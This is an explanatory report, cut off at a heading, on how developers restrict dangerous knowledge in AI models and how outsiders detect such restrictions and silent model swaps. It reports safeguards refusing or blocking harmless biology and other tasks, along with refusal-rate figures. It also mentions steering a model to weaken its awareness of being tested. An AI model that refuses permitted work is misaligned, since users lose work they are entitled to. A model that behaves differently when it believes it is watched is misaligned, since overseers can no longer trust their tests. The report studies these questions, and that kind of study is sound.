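A developer who tries to weaken a model in only one science may find it hard to avoid weakening it in others. Researchers have tested this by training their own models without medicine, biology, virology and other subjects, then measuring what else the models lost. The models usually kept almost all of their general abilities, but sometimes became slightly worse at neighbouring sciences. How much worse depended partly on where the researchers drew the boundary of the removed subject.

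### Why knowledge is hard to cut out

A vaccine designer needs to know how viruses enter cells, and so does someone trying to make a virus more infectious. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call two abilities entangled when a model relies on some of the same learned computation for both. If a developer removes only text about biological weapons, the model may learn enough from ordinary biology to make up for the missing text. If the developer removes enough biology to prevent that, biologists will have little use for the model. Cloud and colleagues don't expect any method to avoid this trade-off, though they think some methods could make it less severe.

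Models can also learn about a subject from text on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Facts about viruses are probably scattered in the same way through news reports, medical advice and history books.

A capable model can also work out things that nobody told it, so removing every document that states a fact may not remove the model's knowledge of it. Claude Opus 5, for example, became several times better at writing exploits although Anthropic had avoided training it on security tasks. Later training can also restore removed abilities, sometimes by accident, though some removal methods withstand this much better than others.

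### Leaving documents out

The largest of the language-model experiments was *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list based on biology papers, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

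*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than half of the text it removed from the training data was harmless, either ordinary science or something even less relevant.

The *Deep Ignorance* team used the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to measure what the models had lost. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, close to the roughly 50% at which the team stopped training its unfiltered model. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

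The team found no noticeable damage outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Its test of harmless biology covered school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with WMDP. A model could therefore have lost a great deal of legitimate virology without scoring lower on this test.

The filtered models could still answer questions about a biology paper well when the researchers supplied its abstract. Filtering had removed many facts but left the models able to read about the subject. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, but it also helps legitimate scientists, who can supply the papers they need. The researchers suggest that a company could give only its trusted users access to a database of restricted material.

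The team also added false biology to the training data, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, so filtering alone worked better in this experiment. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to improve their guesses.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

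(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model had little expertise, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on an expert model. If filtering removed the same share of the advantage from a model that scored 80%, that model would still score about 62%.

At the filter setting Anthropic chose, general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science showed no significant drop. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology. A developer who wanted to remove more than a third of the advantage would probably have had to accept some damage there.

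Anthropic also found that a filter that does well in testing can fail on real training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier at sorting artificial examples into harmful and harmless. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training documents, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering.

### Leaving out individual words

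Removing a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, so a model could learn from a news report about a drought without learning from a sentence in it about an infection. They removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They used medicine as a proxy for more dangerous subjects because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

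The researchers measured the effect using loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. Suppose training a filtered model takes C units of computing, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text after only c units. The fraction

r = c / C

shows how much of the training still counts towards medicine. If r is 1, the filter did nothing. For the largest model, r was about 1/30 when the researchers filtered whole documents and less than 1/7,000 when they filtered tokens. In other words, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing.

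The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also lowered their biology scores slightly, but did not affect their scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. This is one of the cleanest results in the field, although the researchers counted virology, anatomy and medical genetics as medicine. They therefore treated any loss in those subjects as intended, even though an anatomy teacher would consider it damage.

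Someone who knew no medicine might not have noticed the gaps in the models' knowledge. One model called bone cysts a type of bacteria, and another gave a fluent answer that listed cancer among the conditions dry lips can indicate. The researchers could train a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, and in one version it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same training. A developer could therefore replace some of these bad answers with open refusals.

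The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If a developer filtered out both subjects and later wanted the model to decline only questions about infection, the model might have trouble telling those from neurology questions, so the refusal might have to cover medicine more broadly.

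### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer that filters its training data has to train two models if it wants a full version for vetted scientists and a restricted one for everyone else. To avoid this, researchers have tried to make a model store a subject in one part of its network that they can delete after training.

Cloud and colleagues tested their version, gradient routing, on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the virology part of the model at first did more harm outside the target field than inside it, raising loss by 1.94 on general educational web pages and by 1.69 on text related to biological threats.

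Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after the researchers also retrained the model on a little virology, its loss was 0.18 above the original level on the threat-related text, but only 0.03 above it on the general pages. In the usual units, the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than it originally had on the threat-related text, and about 3% less on the general pages. The researchers had marked only 20 tokens as virology. Loss on the threat-related text was still 0.17 higher when they ignored those tokens, so the method had affected more than the model's predictions of those tokens.

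Shilov and colleagues developed a successor called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environmental science.

The model trained with only the biology articles filtered out was worse at those three neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything. The researchers had expected this, since biology articles contain a lot of chemistry and medicine. Both filtered models became slightly better at general subjects such as history and culture, because those subjects made up more of their training. Whether the same model appears to have got worse therefore depends on the subject tested.

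Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. In neighbouring subjects, the model fell between the two filtered models, keeping some chemistry and medicine that the stricter filter removed. Its loss on history, culture and similar subjects was slightly higher, as if the researchers had trained it with about 5% less compute.

The method also handled unlabelled documents better. In a separate test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining parts of the model learned only as much from that text as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all of it. This matters for subjects such as virology, where a developer can't expect to find every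 relevant paragraph.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present the newest version in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate small module for each restricted subject. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model.

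Removing a module left the model about as weak in that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data, and its general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. But the researchers measured general performance on a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, so removing virology could hurt immunology quite badly without changing the average much.

An earlier test on children's stories shows how much ability can remain after a topic is removed. In one version, Roland and colleagues kept stories about alien encounters and removed three other topics, including deadlines. On stories about deadlines, their measure, which is much like r, was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Both models still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed more than 60% of its training. This makes sense, because a story about a deadline uses mostly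 the same words as any other story. A field that shares most of its language and ideas with its neighbours would probably be just as hard to remove.

Anthropic collaborated on the research but hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

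### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning would be much cheaper, because a developer could apply it to a finished model. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and RMU, an unlearning method that became a standard for comparison. RMU scrambles a model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve its response to everything else.

A model can seem to know less after RMU than after filtering. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the unlearned models started with much higher loss on medical text than the filtered ones, but they relearned the subject fastest, and the difference in speed grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to match an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in relearning between their method and RMU on Wikipedia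 biology. A very low score right after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge was removed.

Roland and colleagues similarly concluded that MaxEnt, another method that developers can apply to existing models, had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, because the model treated with MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of the model trained on everything. These results cover two methods on fairly small models, but two other groups had already found much the same weakness in RMU.

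Suppression can also hurt legitimate users in ways that filtering doesn't. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. It had minor effects on general tests, but the models often failed to answer questions about biological threats even when given a passage containing the answer. A virologist who pasted in a paper and asked about its results could have the same problem. The paper also found that circuit breaking and filtering worked best together, which suggests that a developer concerned only with safety might accept this drawback.

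### What filtering left behind in biology models

A team from Scale AI, Princeton and other institutions built BioRiskEval to test biology models such as Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. The test measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations on a virus and how likely a virus is to cause disease.

The exclusion had clearly reduced the ability of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to predict the excluded viral sequences. It was worse at predicting them than harmless ones like those in its training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the model could regain this ability with little effort.

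Filtering the training data had not removed other knowledge relevant to viruses. The researchers found signals inside the original Evo 2 model that helped predict the effects of mutations in viruses. These predictions were about as good as those from ESM2, a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 had probably learned rules from other organisms that also apply to viruses, since mutations can damage proteins in similar ways in both.

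But the predictions were still poor, with a correlation of only around 0.2 with measured effects. Wei and colleagues consider this far too low for reliable misuse. They also had data on disease severity only for influenza A. ESM2 is a different kind of model, so the comparison can't show how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been. Maiwald and colleagues' matched protein models, where the loss was mainly on viral proteins, are better evidence on that question.

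The two results are consistent because filtering can make a biology model noticeably worse at viruses while leaving some useful knowledge of them in place. A virologist would get less accurate results from the model, but its developer couldn't claim to have removed all knowledge of viruses from it.

### Changing the model while it runs

A developer can leave the weights unchanged and weaken the model only when a request looks restricted. Anthropic tried this in Fable 5 with hidden limits meant to make the model less effective at helping with AI development, but early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

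A limit that looks mild on short questions could ruin a long piece of engineering, because each step of reasoning depends on earlier ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a change applied while the model runs spoils 2% of steps at random. The chance of getting through a 50-step problem without a spoiled step would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a two-step question, it would be about 96%.

Steering doesn't always damage a model's other abilities. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 to weaken its suspicion that it was being tested, the quality of its output barely changed. But that suspicion is a fairly narrow tendency. The ability to build a language model draws on programming, mathematics and planning, so it is probably much harder to weaken without affecting other work.

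Run-time limits have a clear advantage for neighbouring fields, because a historian or a chemist gets the full model as long as the system that triggers the limits makes no mistakes. With open fallback, the weaker model's answers are at least coherent, because nobody has interfered with its reasoning. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. The side effects of this approach come from false positives, as biologists discovered in June.

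### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Precision | Side effects | Durability | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Low; discards harmless text too | Little general loss; some in nearby sciences | Good, though supplied text can fill gaps | No notice; answers may be vague or wrong |
| Filtering tokens | Higher | Slight loss in biology when medicine was the target | Better than filtering documents | No notice, unless the developer adds refusals |
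| Removable parts | Fairly high, even with some labels missing | Small general cost in the newer versions | Similar to filtering | No notice, unless the developer names the version |
| Unlearning | Uncertain; may only suppress knowledge | Usually minor on general tests; can block use of supplied text | Poor | No notice; answers may be poor |
| Hidden run-time limits | Depends on what triggers them | Reasoning failures in Anthropic's prototypes | Last as long as the developer keeps them on | No notice |

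Filtering and removable parts have the best record in experiments, but a developer has to choose them before training begins. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can retrain it with one of these methods, or it can use unlearning or run-time limits, for which the evidence is weaker.

### From small models to frontier models

Even the largest language model in these experiments was small and weak by current standards. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its 6.9-billion-parameter models couldn't compete with other open models of similar size. Shilov and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems and call their results a proof of concept. Many of the tests also measured only how well a model predicted text. A model could become a little worse at predicting virology papers and still be just as useful in planning an experiment, or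 become less useful without predicting them any worse.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. Roland and colleagues found the same for GRAM between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Both groups measured the gap between two models, and that gap can widen without the restricted model getting worse.

The useful training a model gets in the restricted field is r × C, where C is the computing used to train it. Suppose r falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while a developer increases C from 1 unit to 100. The restriction is then five times as strong, but useful training in the field has still grown twentyfold, from 0.5 units to 10. Roland and colleagues report that their larger models were better in absolute terms at the subjects they had removed. A frontier model with a successful restriction could therefore still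 be much better at virology than an older model with no restriction.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter missed, or from a few examples in a request. They still think filtering would help, because a model that has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject gives monitoring systems more chances to catch it. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve.

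Companies could answer part of this question by publishing results from matched large models. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of work but reveal little about their training.

Most of these experiments didn't include search tools, and a model that can look up papers needs to remember much less of what is in them. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person could run the same search without the model, so the added danger may be limited when the information is easy to find. But a stronger model may be able to connect findings from many papers that a novice couldn't understand, and removing facts from its training data would do little to prevent that.

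## What do benchmark comparisons reveal about restricted models?

Outsiders rarely have an unrestricted copy of a commercial model to compare with, but they can compare the model's benchmark scores with another model's in several fields and see whether the difference in one field is out of line with the rest. For example, a model that scores ten points higher than its predecessor in law, history and programming but no higher in virology deserves a closer look.

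Claude Fable 5 is a good test of this method because Anthropic has disclosed which fields it restricts. The table uses scores from Anthropic's June system card. Each figure is Fable 5's score minus the other model's.

| Test | Minus Mythos 5 (twin) | Minus Opus 4.8 (predecessor) | Minus GPT-5.5 (rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | −0.3 | +10.8 | +21.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 0.0 | +1.6 | +6.3 |
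| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | −3.7 | +1.6 | +0.9 |

Fable 5 scores noticeably lower than its unrestricted twin, Mythos 5, only on Terminal-Bench, where its safeguards often intervened. Without the Mythos 5 scores, the results are much harder to interpret. Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro but by only 1.6 points each on Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, so an outsider comparing just those two models might suspect that restrictions lowered both scores. That would be a mistake for OSWorld, where Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got the same score.

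The comparison with GPT-5.5 could also mislead, because the safeguards explain only a small part of the change in Fable 5's lead between benchmarks. That lead shrinks from 21.4 points on SWE-bench Pro to 0.9 on Terminal-Bench, but Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks almost as much, from 21.7 points to 4.6.

Comparing Fable 5 with its twin, Mythos 5, gives the clearest answer, but independent testers couldn't run Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. They had to test Fable 5 with its safeguards on and decide what to do when they intervened.

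### How independent testers scored Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever the safeguards flagged. It ranked Fable 5 first on its ten-test Intelligence Index, with a single blended score of 64.9.

Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in the index, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work. Opus 4.8 scored a few percent lower on the whole index, so replacing 8% of the answers probably changed the total by a fraction of a point. A blended index is a reasonable guide to what a customer with fallback gets, but it would be a poor way to discover a restriction.

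Vals AI, another benchmarking company, also enabled fallback. In its June results, it reported that Fable 5 refused many biology and cybersecurity questions and that the refusals mainly affected four tests, including Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It also describes a second set of scores, in which Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

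Under the stricter scoring, Fable 5's result on the overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Someone who looked only at the overall index would have missed a restriction that affected more than a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for the September version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

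| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The small loss in legal research suggests that the safeguards sometimes intervene well outside biology and cybersecurity. The choice of scoring can also matter a lot, as on SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Based on the percentages, 32 of those 195 tasks succeeded, as did 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 did alone. Its success rate when working alone was therefore about 42%, far above either published score. But those 67 tasks may have been unusually easy, so 42% isn't a fair estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on the whole test without safeguards.

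The third group of testers separated the two kinds of task. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional projects in 55 fields, built with more than 250 experts. A computer checks the finished work against reference answers or a scoring guide. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that the service sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task.

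On tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, its pass rate was 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's results help check whether the diverted tasks were simply harder. If its two figures cover the same groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, because its combined rate is slightly higher. The Claude system did about five points worse on the diverted tasks. A weaker substitute would produce this pattern.

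The published rates are slightly inconsistent, though. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the scored tasks, Fable 5's combined rate would be about 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% would mean that they diverted only about 15%. The refusal count and the scores may cover different sets of tasks. Chance could also account for much of the five-point fall. If the evaluators used only the benchmark's 150 public tasks, for example, 35% would be about 52 tasks, and the fall would amount to fewer than three of them.

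The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, published no verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required the model's users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation withheld its private questions because it didn't want to expose them.

### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench allows a closer look because Anthropic published scores for Fable 5, its twin and its fallback model, all at the same effort setting. Anthropic ran each of the test's 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials per model. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial.

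Suppose the safeguards had picked trials at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it does on average. Fable 5 would then have scored:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

It actually scored 84.3, which is 2.6 points lower, or about 12 trials.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they should do equally well in trials where no safeguard intervenes. If so, the whole 3.7-point gap between them comes from the 20.9% of trials that Opus 4.8 finished:

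3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7

The success rate in those trials was therefore about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's would have been on the same tasks. Across the whole test, Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points lower than Mythos 5.

One possible explanation is that the safeguards flag tasks on which Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by much more than it does on the others. General difficulty wouldn't be enough, because Mythos 5 had to do the same tasks. If Opus 4.8 trailed by 17.7 points on the flagged fifth of the test and by 2.0 points on the rest, its average deficit would be the 5.3 points that Anthropic reported. This is quite plausible, since the safeguards target security work, where Mythos 5 has a particularly large advantage.

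The switch itself may also worsen the results. Opus 4.8 takes over after Fable, a stronger model, has already changed some files and perhaps followed a plan that Opus would not have produced. Programmers often have similar trouble when they take over a colleague's half-finished program. If this is the cause, a user could do better by using Opus from the start than by starting with Fable and being switched midway.

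Chance could also account for the shortfall. If every trial were independent, the standard error of the 2.6-point difference would be about 2.1 points. That probably overstates the noise, since all three models did the same 89 tasks. But the machines and software used for a test also add some variation. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same configuration.

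The September results from Vals AI make chance seem less likely to be the full explanation, although they cover Fable 5.1 and newer fallback models. Fallback helped with 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench task runs. The two published scores imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%). The 267 runs are presumably three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, so the 23 could come from as few as eight different tasks. This is weak evidence, but the difference is in the same direction as in Anthropic's figures.

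Anthropic could separate the first two explanations with results it already has, because Opus 4.8 also attempted every task from the beginning. If it did just as badly on the flagged tasks in those runs, the tasks are the problem, but if it did much better, the problem is the switch. Outsiders can't make this comparison from three averages.

### Scores that change for other reasons

Comparing a model with its own earlier scores seems safer than comparing it with a rival, and sometimes it works well. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), from Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, reported Fable 5's initial standing on a software engineering test. Mercor tested the model again after Anthropic brought it back with added safeguards, and *Fable 5 is back* reported that its lead over Opus 4.8 was now only 9.5 points.

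Almost all of the loss was in observability, which means finding faults from the data that running software produces. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% in that category, and from 61.33% to 59.33% on integration tasks. On a separate test of professional work in law, banking and consulting, it solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

This is the pattern the method is designed to detect, and the timing makes the safeguards a likely cause. Searching a live system's records for a fault can look much like searching the system for a weakness. But Mercor also wrote that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". A reader who didn't know about the safeguards could conclude that the model had become less skilled, when it may have been just as skilled but stopped more often.

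Other changes can produce gaps of a similar size. Luca Compagna of the software security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that required fixing security flaws in real programs. In the first run, the model produced working code for 59.8% of tasks and a secure fix for 19.0%. A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 72.6% and 29% on the same tasks with a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results.

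The harness may have helped the model work better. Since these were security tasks, it may also have changed how often the safeguards intervened or what happened when they did, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

A model's score can also fall because the benchmark changed. A week after launch, Fable 5 dropped from 64.9 to 60 when Artificial Analysis revised its index. Opus 4.8 also lost several points in the revision, so the new test explains the drop. Someone who compared only Fable 5's two scores might have thought that Anthropic had made the model worse.

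Comparing scores from two testers is just as risky. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5, and Artificial Analysis reported 53% for Fable 5. Almost four points of that six-point gap probably come from differences in how the two organisations ran the exam rather than from the restriction, because Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% in Anthropic's test and only about 46% in Artificial Analysis's.

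The safeguards also keep changing. Scores from June predate the narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, so they don't describe the current service. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output. That figure is a share of tokens and can't be compared directly with June's 8%, which is a share of tasks. A flagged science question with a short answer counts as one task but adds very few tokens, so the two figures don't show whether the safeguards intervened less often in September.

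Differences in safeguards can affect which of a company's own models looks better. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model, including Fable 5, on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult agent tasks. According to a footnote, Opus 4.8 took over whenever safeguards stopped either model. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's, and Opus 4.8 scored less than half as well as Opus 5 on this test. If many of the tasks resembled security work, the much weaker Opus 4.8 would have handled more of Fable 5's tasks than of Opus 5's. Some of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 could therefore come from its lighter restrictions. The launch post doesn't report how often Opus 4.8 took over during the test, so readers can't estimate how much.

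### Biology scores and company rankings

Ranking companies by their models' scores on a biology test may not show which of them have weakened their models, because a low score can come from a model that knows little or from one that refuses to answer. This problem can also affect rankings based on WMDP-Bio, the biology section of the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, which is an obvious choice because it covers subjects that developers have reason to restrict.

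Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond show how large the error can be. The 37.6-point gap between its two scores comes from questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The final answers to another 6.8% of questions were wrong, and the safeguards may have blocked some of those too, so they blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test. Fable 5 correctly answered between 89% and 100% of the questions that weren't blocked.

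The strict score of 55.56% still ranked the restricted model 94th, among models that presumably knew much less science. The blended score of 93.18% almost hides the restriction. It is less than a point below the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions. Anthropic considers the test too easy to separate its best models and plans to stop using it.

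The same thing can happen on WMDP-Bio. Suppose company A's model refuses 70% of the questions and gets 84% of the rest right. If refusals count as errors, it scores about 25%, which is what guessing would give on a test with four options. Company B's model answers every question at random and also scores about 25%. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the two models had equally little knowledge of the subject.

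The difference would be obvious from the number of refusals. But leaving refusals out of the score is only a partial solution, because a model may answer harmless-sounding questions and refuse more advanced ones. Company A's 84% could then come mainly from easy questions.

The scoring method can also favour downloadable models. Researchers can run these on their own computers and check which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a refusal can't lower its score. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, researchers often have to ask for a written answer, and a refusal can lower the score. A table that mixes the two methods may make the downloadable models look more knowledgeable than the others even when they aren't.

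Even after correcting for refusals, a model's rank on a biology benchmark reflects its general ability as well as any restrictions. A small model will usually do worse at biology than a large one, whether or not its developer filtered the training data. A fairer approach is to predict each model's biology score from its scores in physics, history and other subjects, then look for models that fall well short of the prediction. A model that scored 15 points below its prediction would be more suspicious than one that was mediocre at everything. The predictions would be rough, though, because there are only a handful of leading companies and each uses different training data.

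Even a large shortfall wouldn't reveal a developer's motive. A model whose developer removed papers about viruses for fear of misuse could get the same score on WMDP-Bio as one whose developer never bought access to them. A low score alone couldn't have shown that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss. Outsiders know about the filtering because OpenAI disclosed it.

A normal score doesn't rule out a restriction either. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some. The company still judged Mythos 5 stronger in this area because of other evidence. In the launch post, it said Opus 5 still had important limitations in long, independent research tasks. A restriction that affected only such long tasks could leave scores on short questions unchanged.

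Tests built around realistic projects can detect more of this if testers measure the quality of answers separately from refusals. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, did this for biological data analysis in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. It found that Fable 5.1 avoided many of the reasoning mistakes that Opus 5 made and used more careful statistics. But the safeguards blocked many tasks, including harmless ones, and sometimes stopped the model well into an analysis. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists commonly use for measurements from individual cells, so the data may have triggered them, rather than the original request.

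LatchBio also found fewer refusals for work on model organisms (widely studied species such as mice and fruit flies), for building data-processing software, and for genomic tasks that didn't require the model to interpret the results. A single average for biology would hide these differences between tasks, and two biology benchmarks could give very different impressions of the same model depending on how much of this work each contained.

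## Can outsiders detect a silent change by querying the service?

Outsiders can also test whether a service still runs the model it names. A company that resells access to Claude or Llama could save money by quietly switching to a cheaper model, and its customers would see only the output. Researchers can now detect many such swaps, often for less than a dollar. A restriction in one field is much harder to find this way, because it may leave almost every answer unchanged.

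### Comparing two sets of answers

The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the service. Models generate text partly at random, so even two identical copies will answer differently. The tester therefore has to decide whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from the service as from the reference.

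To do this, the tester boils the difference between the two sets down to a single number, the test statistic. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, provided the starting point for much of the later work. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matched, then calculated:

W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities between answers within each set, and B is the average similarity between answers from different sets. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero.

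A result above zero may still be due to chance. To check, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service fails the test. A service identical to the reference would then fail about 5% of the time. The tester chooses this false-alarm rate in advance, and lowering it makes real changes easier to miss.

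Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts based on Wikipedia, with about 10 answers to each, and typically detected 77.4% of cases in which they had watermarked a model's text or run the model with less precise arithmetic. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, whereas fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance. A flagged service wasn't necessarily worse, since the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in programming scores.

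### Watching one service over time

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running that test every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while its own method would cost $0.14. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services reveal the highest of these. The researchers send the letter "x" many times, ask for one token in reply each time, record the probabilities and test whether their averages have shifted.

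In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which changes the weights very slightly. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

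Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, revealed any probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that some of them then developed, which needs only text. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to its minimum, even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two answers disappears. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, the public changelog of the provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

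Both methods can compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones, so the tester needs no outside reference. But a positive result doesn't show whether the company changed the model, its instructions or the machines it runs on.

### Facts and tools as fingerprints

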